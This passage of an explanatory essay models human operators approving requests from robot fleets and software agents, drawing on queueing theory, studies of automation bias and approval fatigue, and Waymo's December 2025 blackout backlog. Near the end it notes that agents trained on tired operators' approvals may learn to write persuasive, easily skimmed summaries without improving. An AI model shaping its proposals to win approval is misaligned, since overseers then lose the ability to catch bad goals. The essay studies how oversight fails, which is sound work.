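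If each stop also includes a 20-second approval request, the operator needs 50 seconds per stop on average, and the crossover falls to 6.4 robots, as in the extended fan-out formula. With a team of eight, utilisation rises from 71% to 91%, and the mean response time rises from 68 seconds to 169. Each stop takes 20 more seconds of the operator's time, but the robot stands still for about 100 seconds longer because every robot ahead of it in line also takes longer.

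### Requests that leave the robot working

If the survey drone keeps photographing while its request is pending, it may soon find something that prompts another request. The usual model is an open queue, in which requests arrive at the same rate no matter how many are already waiting.

Suppose the operator only answers requests, which take 20 seconds each on average, and each robot sends one every 300 seconds on average. Each robot then takes up a fifteenth of the operator's time.

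Let *c* be the average time an answer takes and *R* the mean response. A new request takes *c* seconds to answer, plus *c* seconds for each request already there. The average number already there is the arrival rate multiplied by *R*, a relation known as Little's law, and the arrival rate is *u*/*c*. So:

*R* = *c* + *c* × (*u*/*c*) × *R* = *c* + *uR*

which gives:

*R* = *c* / (1 − *u*)

When each answer takes 20 seconds, the mean response time is 67 seconds at 70% utilisation and 200 seconds at 90%. Twelve robots would use 80% of the operator's time and wait an average of 100 seconds for an answer. Fourteen would use 93% and wait an average of five minutes. With fifteen, utilisation reaches 100% and the backlog grows without limit, because the operator has no spare time to make up for idle moments.

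Sixteen robots send 192 requests an hour to an operator who can answer 180, so the backlog grows by about 12 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, nearly 100 requests are waiting, and a new one would wait more than half an hour.

All sixteen robots keep working while they wait for approval, so a count of active robots would not reveal the problem, but they spend longer and longer on goals they have already proposed to drop.

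The open-queue model overstates the backlog if each robot may have only one request pending at a time, because the backlog then can't exceed the number of robots. The queue then behaves like the machine-repair queue, except that robots don't stand idle while they wait.

Some requests also join the queue more than once. In the Navy researchers' network, a task can return to a server it has already visited. Similarly, a request returns to the operator when the operator asks a drone to collect more evidence. If twelve robots keep the operator busy 80% of the time before any repeats, and one answer in five sends the request back for another 20-second look, utilisation rises to 100%.

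The queue can also depend on how much answering times vary, even when their average stays the same. In the next table, only this variation changes, while the number of robots stays at twelve, the average answering time at 20 seconds and utilisation at 80%.

| How long answers take | Mean response (s) |
|---|---|
| Always 20 s | 60 |
| Exponential, averaging 20 s | 100 |
| Nine in ten take 10 s, one in ten takes 110 s | 150 |

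Most requests in the last row are quicker to answer than those in the first, but they wait longer because they get stuck behind the occasional hard one. A robot that mostly asks about routes and sometimes about goals could produce this pattern. In *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme (2009) found a similar effect in simulation, where differences of more than 40% in service times lengthened vehicles' average waits.

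### Requests that expire

The survey drone's request to follow a vehicle is useful only while the vehicle is in sight. In the open queue, the chance that an answer takes longer than *T* seconds is:

P(late) = exp(−(1 − *u*) × *T* / *c*)

If the vehicle will be out of sight in 60 seconds and the operator takes 20 seconds on average to decide, the answer comes too late 41% of the time at 70% utilisation and 74% of the time at 90%. Even with no queue, about 5% of answers would be late because some decisions take more than a minute.

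If the operator answers requests in the order they arrive and discovers that a request is out of date only after working through it, late answers take as much time as useful ones.

| Utilisation | Requests per hour | Answered too late | Useful answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 22% | 70 |
| 64% | 115 | 34% | 76 |
| 70% | 126 | 41% | 75 |
| 80% | 144 | 55% | 65 |
| 90% | 162 | 74% | 42 |
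| 95% | 171 | 86% | 24 |

The number of useful answers peaks at about 64% utilisation and then falls, even though the operator keeps answering more requests per hour. If requests stayed valid for five minutes, the peak would come at about 83% instead.

Once requests arrive faster than the operator can answer them, very few answers are useful. With sixteen robots, the backlog grows by about 12 requests an hour, so within roughly 15 minutes three requests are waiting, which take a minute to answer. A typical new request then expires before the operator reaches it. The operator still spends time studying a vehicle that has already gone, and the next request expires in the meantime. Eventually the operator is answering 180 requests an hour, almost all of them too late. With ten robots, the same operator would give about 76 useful answers an hour.

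This is a collapse, unlike the plateau with blocking requests, where an operator with twenty robots still kept nine running. Working through the queue in order doesn't help. To recover, the operator has to skip expired requests or the robots have to ask less often.

The collapse depends on expired requests staying in the line. The QinetiQ system put a timeout on each request, and if software removes requests as they expire, the operator always has an unexpired one to work on. (Answering the newest first would have a similar effect.) But someone has to set the timeout, and the vehicle may leave before it ends. A request can also expire while the operator is considering it, which wastes the time already spent. And if a drone responds to a timeout by asking again, removing its old request doesn't shorten the line.

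Operators may also slow down under load, since they have more proposals to compare. Suppose a long queue raises the average answering time from 20 seconds to 25. Thirteen robots send 156 requests an hour. The operator can answer 180 an hour at 20 seconds each and keeps up, but can answer only 144 at 25 seconds, so the backlog grows by 12 an hour.

An operator can therefore keep up with thirteen robots in the morning but not in the afternoon. A burst of requests lengthens the queue, which slows the operator down, so the queue keeps growing after the burst ends. If requests expire, the operator stops giving useful answers at thirteen robots instead of sixteen.

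### The 70% limit

Researchers often recommend that operators be busy no more than about 70% of the time. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) reviews where the figure comes from. In 1978 Schmidt applied a queueing model to simulated air traffic control and found that the average delay rose rapidly as utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy, went from 65% to 75%. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found that people who redirected cruise missiles did significantly worse above 70%. A 2010 experiment found the same limit for operators who controlled several drones with the help of planning algorithms.

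Cummings and Guerlain studied a task closer to approving goals than the tasks in most robot experiments. Operators had to decide which highly autonomous missiles to divert in flight to urgent new targets. Forty-two US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing secondary tasks of varying complexity. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three performance measures and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain point to a similar decline among air traffic controllers who handled 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11. They suggest that 70% utilization could be a general guide for deciding how many operators a system needs. Because the experiment tested only three numbers of missiles, it shows only roughly where the decline starts.

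A queue would produce Schmidt's result even if the operator never got tired or confused. By the open-queue formula, the mean response time is 2.9 times the answering time at 65% utilisation and 4 times at 75%. The curve gets steadily steeper, with no threshold at 70%. The missile experiment is better evidence that operators themselves get worse, because their situation awareness also fell. But the targets were urgent, so part of the drop in performance could have come from good decisions made too late.

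Measured utilisation may also understate how busy operators are, because software can't easily detect when they are checking the map for missiles that need redirecting. An operator logged as busy 70% of the time may have hardly any spare time.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of utilisation more directly. Twenty-eight students with no experience of air traffic control set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. Between breaks, a new aircraft appeared as soon as they had dealt with the last one. Breaks lasted from 7.5 to 30 seconds, and each was followed by enough work to bring utilisation over the break and the work combined to 90%.

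Errors rose steadily with utilisation, with no threshold. On the fitted line, the chance of failing to prevent a collision rises from about 28% at 33% utilisation to 36% at 90%. The researchers found no sign that the effect built up from one stretch of work to the next. But the students were busy about 90% of the time overall, and the low utilisation readings all came just after a break. The experiment therefore shows how errors increase after a short rest, which may differ from how people perform when they are busy a third of the time all day.

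A sensible planning figure is 70%, but there is no good reason to expect a sudden collapse at that level. In the machine-repair calculation, seven of the example robots keep their operator busy 64% of the time, and eight do so 71% of the time. If each stop also includes a 20-second request, the operator is busy 68% of the time with five robots and 78% with six. A designer who wants to stay near 70% would assign seven or eight robots without approvals, where the fan-out formulas allow ten, and five with approvals, where they allow 6.4.

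Staying well below 70% utilisation doesn't guarantee short waits either. The ten-robot estimate from *Reverse to Advance* ranged from 8.5% to 30.8%. The robot that handled test tubes needed the most help, 42 seconds for 1,365 seconds of running, because it sometimes failed to reset the scene for its next attempt. The robot that put disks on a rod needed the least, 21 seconds for 2,472 seconds of running.

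Supervising ten test-tube robots takes up 30.8% of the operator's time on average. But if someone turned off the lights and all ten stopped at the same moment, each needing 42 seconds of attention, the last would wait more than six minutes, even though average utilisation over the whole run would still be 30.8%. Even if the robots don't stop for a shared reason, an operator who is 30.8% busy answering 20-second requests in the open queue would miss a 60-second deadline about one time in eight.

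### Simulating a less perfect operator

These formulas assume that the operator notices every request, turns to it immediately and never chooses the wrong one. A discrete-event simulation can drop those assumptions. It moves from one event to the next, such as a robot stopping or the operator finishing with a robot, and adds up the waits.

Cummings and Mitchell note that earlier experiments had put the number of vehicles one person can handle at anywhere from 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. They add that very little research had gone into models that could predict the number.

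Nehme and Cummings built a simulation in which a single operator serves several streams of events, one for each vehicle. The countdown to a vehicle's next event starts when its last interaction ends, so this is essentially a machine-repair queue. They then adjust both of the vehicle's times to reflect the operator's behaviour:

actual neglect time = NT × (LON + χ)

actual interaction time = IT × (LOI + φ + τ)

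LON, the level of neglect, is 1 for an operator who returns when the vehicle needs help and 0.5 for one who returns in half that time. χ is the extra delay from lost awareness. It ranges from 0 to 0.25 and is highest when the operator is very busy or has very little to do. LOI, the level of interaction, is how long the operator chooses to spend on a vehicle relative to the time it needs. φ and τ add time for switching to a different type of vehicle or task.

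Multiplying χ by neglect time means that operators are slower to notice the vehicles they visit least often. At the maximum χ of 0.25, the example robot would sit stopped and unnoticed for 67.5 seconds in every cycle, and a more autonomous robot would go unnoticed for longer.

Nehme and Cummings simulated teams of three vehicles. In the simplest team, each aircraft had a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds. Leaving aside χ and any waiting, an operator who waited the full 60 seconds before returning to each aircraft would be busy 43% of the time. One who returned after 30 seconds would be busy 75% of the time. An operator who returns early out of distrust can therefore exceed the 70% utilisation limit before any robot makes a request.

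Across the simulated teams and strategies, performance fell as utilisation rose, with a correlation of −0.90. The researchers had built into χ the assumption that busy people perform worse, and they link the shape of the result to it, so the correlation isn't independent evidence for that assumption.

Better evidence comes from *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, by Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, in which 74 people supervised a mixed team of simulated vehicles. The busier people were, the longer vehicles waited because of lapses in attention. Adding this measured relationship to the researchers' simulation made it reproduce the data more accurately and predict better. A similar simulation that left out workload had overestimated how well teams of four, six and eight vehicles would perform. The queue formulas also leave out this effect, so the waits they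 predict are probably too short for a heavily loaded operator.

The evidence that people also do worse when they have little to do is more mixed. Operators' performance did not necessarily suffer in long, quiet missions with networked vehicles. Operators given different amounts of light work tended to be about equally busy, which suggests that they found things to do.

After checking the simulation against data from online experiments, Nehme used it to look for design improvements, including some that it predicted would cut vehicles' average waits by 30%. Nehme then made a few of the recommended changes and confirmed the predicted benefit in another set of experiments with people, which is a harder test of the simulation than fitting it to data already collected.

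Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, simulate operators using samples from the logs of real sessions instead of assuming a curve. They take four kinds of sample: how a vehicle's state changes while the operator attends to it, how it changes while the vehicle is alone, how long the operator takes to pick the next vehicle, and which one they pick. The simulation repeatedly draws a delay and a choice of vehicle, plays out an interaction, and leaves that vehicle alone again, while the others carry on. It favours samples from similar situations at a similar point in the mission.

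The delay between interactions includes both the time an operator spends working out what is going on and the time spent just watching, because the logs don't record what the operator was thinking. This is an advantage over the queue formulas, in which an operator never watches while a robot waits. Crandall and colleagues report that the method accurately described teams in a search-and-rescue task and could predict how changes to the interface or the vehicles' autonomy would affect performance.

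Approval requests would be harder to simulate this way. The method needs logs from people who have used a similar system. It also assumes that the robots' tasks are independent, which isn't true when three drones ask to follow the same vehicle.

Another difficulty is that an operator can keep up with the queue by rushing. Nehme and Cummings' equations represent this with an LOI below 1, which means the operator gives each vehicle less time than it needs. If the operator spends 10 seconds on each request instead of 20, the sixteen robots that caused the collapse take up only 53% of the operator's time, and the backlog disappears. Nehme and Cummings' performance score includes the quality of each interaction as well as its timeliness, but they varied the teams, how soon the operator returned and the order of service, not how long the operator spent on each vehicle. Their results therefore don't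 show how much worse the hurried answers would be.

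## Approving without checking under load

The robots must ask before changing goals so that somebody can stop a bad goal. An operator who rushes to clear a backlog of requests may approve bad goals along with good ones. That operator can still appear to manage a bigger team, because counts of waiting requests and active robots don't show whether bad goals were approved.

### How faster answers let bad goals through

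Suppose 10 of every 100 goals the robots propose are wrong. An operator who checks each request for 20 seconds catches 8 of them, and one who checks for 5 seconds catches 3. Neither rejects any good goals. The shorter check lets the operator clear four times as many requests in the same time, but wrong approvals rise from 2 to 7 per 100 requests.

The next table applies these checks to the open queue. As before, each robot sends a request every 300 seconds on average, and the operator does nothing but answer requests.

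| Robots | Check | Utilisation | Mean response (s) | Requests approved | Wrong goals approved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 s | 80% | 100 | 92% | 2.9 |
| 12 | 5 s | 20% | 6 | 97% | 10.1 |
| 48 | 5 s | 80% | 25 | 97% | 40.3 |

With twelve robots, the faster operator looks better on everything a manager would normally measure. Robots get an answer in 6 seconds instead of 100, and utilisation falls far below the recommended 70%, so the manager might reasonably assign more robots. With 48, the operator is as busy as the careful operator was with twelve. Fan-out seems to have quadrupled, but about 40 wrong goals an hour now get through instead of 3. The approval rate rises only from 92% to 97%, a change the manager could easily miss.

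Hurrying is sometimes the right choice. Over 100 requests, the shorter check saves 1,500 seconds but lets through five more wrong goals, so catching each of those five would take 300 seconds of the operator's time. That is too long if a wrong goal makes a drone follow a tractor for a minute before somebody calls it back, but worthwhile if the drone would otherwise abandon a search for a missing person. An operator who speeds up because the queue is long may hurry through requests where a mistake would be serious as well as those where it would be minor.

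### Drone operators and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion, even a wrong one, instead of using one's own judgement. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which people supervised drones that explained their decisions. Online participants correctly answered 62.5% of questions about the state of the mission when the drones decided correctly, and 23% when the drones decided wrongly. Five experts also accepted a wrong decision and believed that the drones had found a person. The researchers concluded that the explanations had made the bias worse, so sending evidence with each request may make operators more likely to approve wrong ones.

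People may even give up a judgement they have already made. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that participants in a simulated threat-identification task reversed their own identifications of enemies and civilians when a robot disagreed with them. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information about who was an enemy.

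Neither experiment tested whether a heavier workload makes the bias worse. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2020) varied the workload in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*. For an hour, 101 students each supervised four simulated aircraft, with advice on two surveillance tasks from software that was right 80% of the time. Their other duties were light for some students and heavy for the rest. The busier students followed the advice less often, although the researchers had expected them to follow it more often to save effort. Conscientious people were especially likely to overrule it. The busier students were also less accurate (77% against 81%) and left more than twice as many images unopened.

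A second experiment with the same simulator examined boredom. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 131 students two hours of undemanding work under management by consent. In one task, software recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the student had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. To answer correctly, the student had to tell enemy tanks from nearly identical friendly ones. The recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for about half the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

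Students followed the more reliable advice far more often, as they should. But in the strike task both groups followed the advice less as time passed. Relative to how accurate it was, they relied on it too much at first and too little by the end. Wohleber and colleagues had expected tired people to rely on the software. They suggest that weighing up the advice took effort, and that students stopped doing it as they tired.

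These two experiments most closely match the case of one person approving requests from several vehicles, and they don't support a simple rule that busy or tired operators approve every request. Some of their operators overruled good advice or never looked at the request. QinetiQ's operators, who felt pressed to answer, also tended to reject goals they were unsure about.

However, the simulated advice was wrong between 13% and 40% of the time, so students saw many mistakes, and they could disagree with just a click. An operator whose robots are nearly always right has less reason to be suspicious, and rejecting a robot's goal can take more work than a click. Both differences make careless approval more likely than it was in the simulator.

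Evidence on time pressure is also mixed. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. Time pressure affected performance with or without software advice, and people who received advice agreed with many incorrect recommendations. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that findings on time pressure conflict and that the effect may depend on the task.

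A designer would therefore have to replace the invented catch rates of 80% and 30% with rates measured for each kind of request. The designer could adapt the task from *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, in which Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, with either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With an added 5-second condition and several vehicles asking at once, the task would be close to the situation in the table.

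### What people do when software agents ask

Software agents, programs that use a language model to run commands, edit files and use online services for someone, now make by far the most approval requests. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during a task. They note that asking a coding agent to reorganise a login system can trigger dozens of requests. People who face so many requests can develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

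Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. They could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. The real share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit that they have stopped reading.

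But about three quarters of them said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If robot operators behave the same way, they might pay more attention to a request to interrupt a survey and follow a vehicle than to the tenth request of the day to move to the next field.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission requests. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

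The second post also reports a test of whether people check what they approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

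This is the best evidence of approval fatigue so far, and the testers did worse than the invented operator who catches 3 wrong requests in 10. The result probably overstates the problem for people doing their own work, because the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline within sessions, since people who get through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, which supported its decision to replace most requests with an automated check. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% is large, and the low starting point suggests that many testers were hardly reading even at first.

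Wrong approvals also occur when there are few requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 people who had to decide whether to allow each action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the others.

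They were therefore checking, but not very strictly. Approval of the unnecessary actions ranged from 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling to 88% for calling the airport to confirm a flight. Some people who approved the call may simply have thought it was a good idea. Robot operators will face the same ambiguity, because a goal nobody assigned can still be worth adopting.

Some requests don't give even a careful person enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, approval was automatic, often because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Someone who approves a setup script, for instance, can't tell from its name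 what the script will delete, so spending 20 seconds on the request instead of 5 would achieve very little.

### How far the software evidence applies to robots

The volume of requests is comparable. If twelve robots each ask every five minutes, the operator gets a request every 25 seconds on average. In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner complained of having to click every 10 seconds. A long run of harmless requests probably makes people less attentive in much the same way, whether the requests concern files or flight paths.

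But operators may pay more attention to a request to change goals than to a request to run a single command. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of the plan rejections are probably just requests for a different plan, but people evidently engage more with a proposal about what to do next than with one step in carrying it out. A drone's request to abandon its survey is closer to a plan. The extra attention could disappear if the drone's goal is worded so narrowly that it has to ask about every detour.

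Robot operators also have less time to answer than users of coding agents. A coding agent can usually wait until its user comes back from lunch, with no harm beyond the delay, but a drone that asks to follow a vehicle will lose it if the answer takes more than a minute. The drone's operator therefore has less freedom to slow down when a request looks odd, and can't save difficult requests for later.

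Mistakes with drones are also harder to undo. One of the interviewed practitioners relied on backups and version control to restore earlier copies of the code, but a drone operator can't recover wasted battery charge or the minutes in which the drone could have photographed a building before smoke reached it. The difference is one of degree, because a coding agent can also make a mistake that can't be undone, such as leaking a password, and a drone operator who notices a mistake quickly can often call the drone back. But an operator who approved the drone's request without reading it is unlikely to be watching the drone.

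The evidence on screen also differs. A picture of a fleeing vehicle is easier to take in than a line of code, so a quick look could reveal more. But a programmer can open and inspect the relevant file, while a drone operator usually has only the drone's sensor data. If the drone has misclassified a shadow as a person, the picture sent with the request may show the same misleading shadow. Another drone's view might settle the matter, but getting it takes time.

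### When a high approval rate is good news

An operator who approves 97% of requests may simply have good robots. Most commands that a coding agent wants to run are routine, and a user who rejected a third of them would mainly be wasting time. The approval rate can't settle the question by itself, because it depends on two unknowns. If the operator never rejects a good goal:

share rejected = share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals caught

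A rejection rate of 3% could mean that 3 proposals in 100 were wrong and the operator caught them all, or that 10 were wrong and the operator caught only 3. The first operator could safely take on more robots, but the second already approves 7 wrong goals in every 100 proposals.

Separating the two cases requires measuring the share of wrong goals the operator catches. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors, called canaries, as Anthropic did with its testers. Ten planted requests would be enough to tell the invented operators apart. If passing means catching at least six, the operator who catches 80% of wrong goals would fail about 3% of the time, and the one who catches 30% would pass about 5% of the time. At one planted request per hundred, the test would take about seven hours with twelve robots.

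Planting bad requests to test the operator is difficult in practice with robots. If the operator approves a planted request, the software must discard the approval, and the robot named in the request must keep working in the meantime. Somebody also has to fake convincing video. If the planted goals are more obviously wrong than the bad goals robots really propose, the operator will seem more careful than they are.

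The result also can't be combined with just any rejection rate. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests, and the testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Dividing 3% by 13.6% would imply that 22% of all commands are dangerous, which is hardly credible. Users also reject harmless commands they don't want, and they may be more careful with their own files than the testers were.

Decision time is easier to collect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest checking whether people take longer over more complex requests. An operator may be careful and still take only 5 seconds to send home a drone with a flat battery, but one who also takes 5 seconds to cancel half a survey is probably not being careful.

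But spending longer on a request doesn't guarantee a better decision. In Yan's experiment, people who had to review every action spent about 8 seconds on each and approved 40% of the unnecessary ones. Another group reviewed only the ten actions left after a model had cleared the routine ones. They spent about 12 seconds on each but approved slightly more of the unnecessary actions, 46%. Their ten requests were harder on average, which may explain the extra time.

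The timing of a change in the rejection rate can help explain it. If operators reject fewer proposals straight after a software update, the proposals may have improved. If they reject fewer towards the end of every shift, while the robots and the work stay the same, fatigue is the likelier explanation. A supervisor can also have someone else review a sample of approved requests without time pressure. In the invented example, about 2% of the careful operator's approvals would be wrong, compared with 7% of the hurried operator's. Such a review needs no fake requests, but the reviewer must be able to tell whether a goal was wrong given what the operator could have known at the time.

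These checks matter more if the robots learn from their operators' answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that software trained on approvals from tired people may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. A drone's proposals could then become more persuasive without improving, and operators would approve a larger share of them.

They also point out that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff as well as to protect them from overload. Measures also lose their value when they become targets. For example, an operator whose manager expects 20 seconds on every difficult request can decide in 5 seconds and wait another 15 before clicking.

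## Approval backlogs and operator ratios in deployed fleets

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car sometimes asks staff to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

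### The evening of the power failure

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's regulator, some traffic signals were dark by noon, and 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and staff took longer to answer. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or call them back to their depots. It resumed service the next day.

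The head of the city's emergency department gave a different account of the early hours, telling a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both accounts could be true, since a few badly placed cars can cause trouble for an ambulance dispatcher without adding much to Waymo's total volume of requests.

The cars logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help, or nearly two for every car that entered the area. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo warns that the count includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for confirmation at a dark signal. The company at first refused to release the number, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout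 timeline*, 2026), but published it three weeks later.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that at least three of the stopped cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

A second queue formed on Waymo's phone line for emergency services. The city called 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. A member of the city's Board of Supervisors contrasted that wait with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. As a result, the people who most needed to tell Waymo which cars to move first couldn't get through.

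### Confirming a manoeuvre

At dark traffic signals, Waymo's cars asked only whether it was safe and appropriate to cross. Their goal of taking the same passenger to the same destination did not change. An operator can probably judge that request more quickly than a drone's proposal to abandon a survey.

The queue is still comparable, because the cars waited for an answer and only a limited number of people could give one.

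Waymo's cars do not always have to wait for an answer to their requests. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers. *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), published with Waymo's letter, says that if nobody responds to a driverless truck's request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

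A vehicle's level of automation may depend on what it does while it waits. On the standard scale of 0 to 5, a level 4 vehicle can reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may need a person to take over. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for advice. A car that pauses in an active lane, in a way that a human driver would not, is arguably level 3.

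### When every robot asks at once

The simple queueing models assume that robots ask independently, so one robot's request doesn't make another's more likely, and busy moments alternate with quiet ones. A power failure violates that assumption because it gives many robots the same reason to ask at once.

If *N* robots ask one operator at once, and each answer takes *c* seconds, then:

time until the last answer = *N* × *c*

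average time until an answer = (*N* + 1) × *c* / 2

If ten robots ask one operator for approval at the same time and each answer takes 20 seconds, the last robot gets its answer after 200 seconds. With forty robots and 30-second answers, the last robot waits 20 minutes and the average robot waits just over ten.

The same forty robots could look manageable on an ordinary day. If each asks independently, once every half hour on average, the operator is busy 67% of the time, just under the recommended 70%, and the open-queue formula gives a mean response time of 90 seconds. Ten or more requests would arrive within the same minute about once in 16 months of round-the-clock operation, so a designer who trusted that figure would see little reason to prepare for forty requests in a minute.

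A burst takes even longer to clear if the operator has other work. If ordinary requests from other robots take up 70% of the operator's time, only 30% is left for the forty robots that asked together, and clearing their requests takes about 67 minutes instead of 20.

Waymo has many operators, so a burst has to be much larger to overwhelm them. Judging by the company's published numbers, the total amount of work was probably not the main problem. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026. If just as many were on duty in December, all 7,000 crossings needed a check and each check took 30 seconds, they could have done all the checks in 50 minutes, and the cars were crossing dark signals for most of a day.

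Several things could explain why a backlog formed anyway. The requests were concentrated in the evening. Some assistants would have been busy with other cities, and Waymo assigns each request only to someone certified to handle it. Answers may have taken much longer than usual, and cars stuck in congestion would have had other reasons to ask for help. Waymo has not published enough to show which of these mattered most.

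### Cars that block other cars

Smith suggests poor queue management as another possible cause. Before Waymo had explained the backlog, Smith speculated that the cars might have lost contact with staff or rejected their advice, but also that companies in this industry often lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Delays could then grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

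Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and an eyewitness told Fortune that five of them were crowding the junction outside his apartment. In a jam like that, the order in which the operator answers requests affects how long the cars take to clear. Suppose five cars stand in a line, each answer takes 20 seconds, and a car that can't move when it gets its answer has to ask again later. If the operator starts at the front, five answers clear the line in 100 seconds. If the operator always starts at the back, the first four answers go to cars that are still blocked, and only the fifth frees a car. The operator then has to start again with the remaining four, and so on, so clearing the line takes 15 answers and five minutes.

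This is a worst case, but an operator who sees each request separately could easily come close to it. Smith points out that software that treats every car as independent makes it hard to free the right one first. Late answers can also create new requests, because a car waiting at a junction adds to the congestion that stops the next car. Waymo has since told the city that it is creating a triage system to prioritize operational problems, which fits Smith's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

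### Whether Waymo should have stopped sooner

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. An earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

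The timeline mostly supports this criticism. Waymo's service ran for nearly an hour after requests surged, and the queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suspending the service doesn't clear the queue immediately, because Waymo let passengers finish their trips and cars returning to a depot may have to cross more dark signals. The best time to withdraw the cars would therefore have been before the surge, while they could still handle the dark signals.

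That was harder to see at the time, because the cars had kept running for hours and the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. But a company can notice that all its cars are starting to send the same request, even if it can't predict how long a power failure will last.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the version of the fan-out formula that includes waiting, said the event showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

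### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Waymo's product director said at the March hearing that the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals during a regional power failure (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

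This removes the common cause of the requests, but it also removes a human check in the unusual conditions for which Waymo introduced it. Waymo says it adopted the confirmations out of caution when its service was new and that they no longer suit a fleet of its current size. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without confirmations, but they would be stronger evidence if Waymo had said how many of them a person confirmed.

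Waymo has also become more willing to withdraw cars early. It tracked a storm that flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, reduced its fleet beforehand, and paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Withdrawing cars early means a smaller *N* when trouble starts, but it depends on a warning, which a substation fire doesn't provide.

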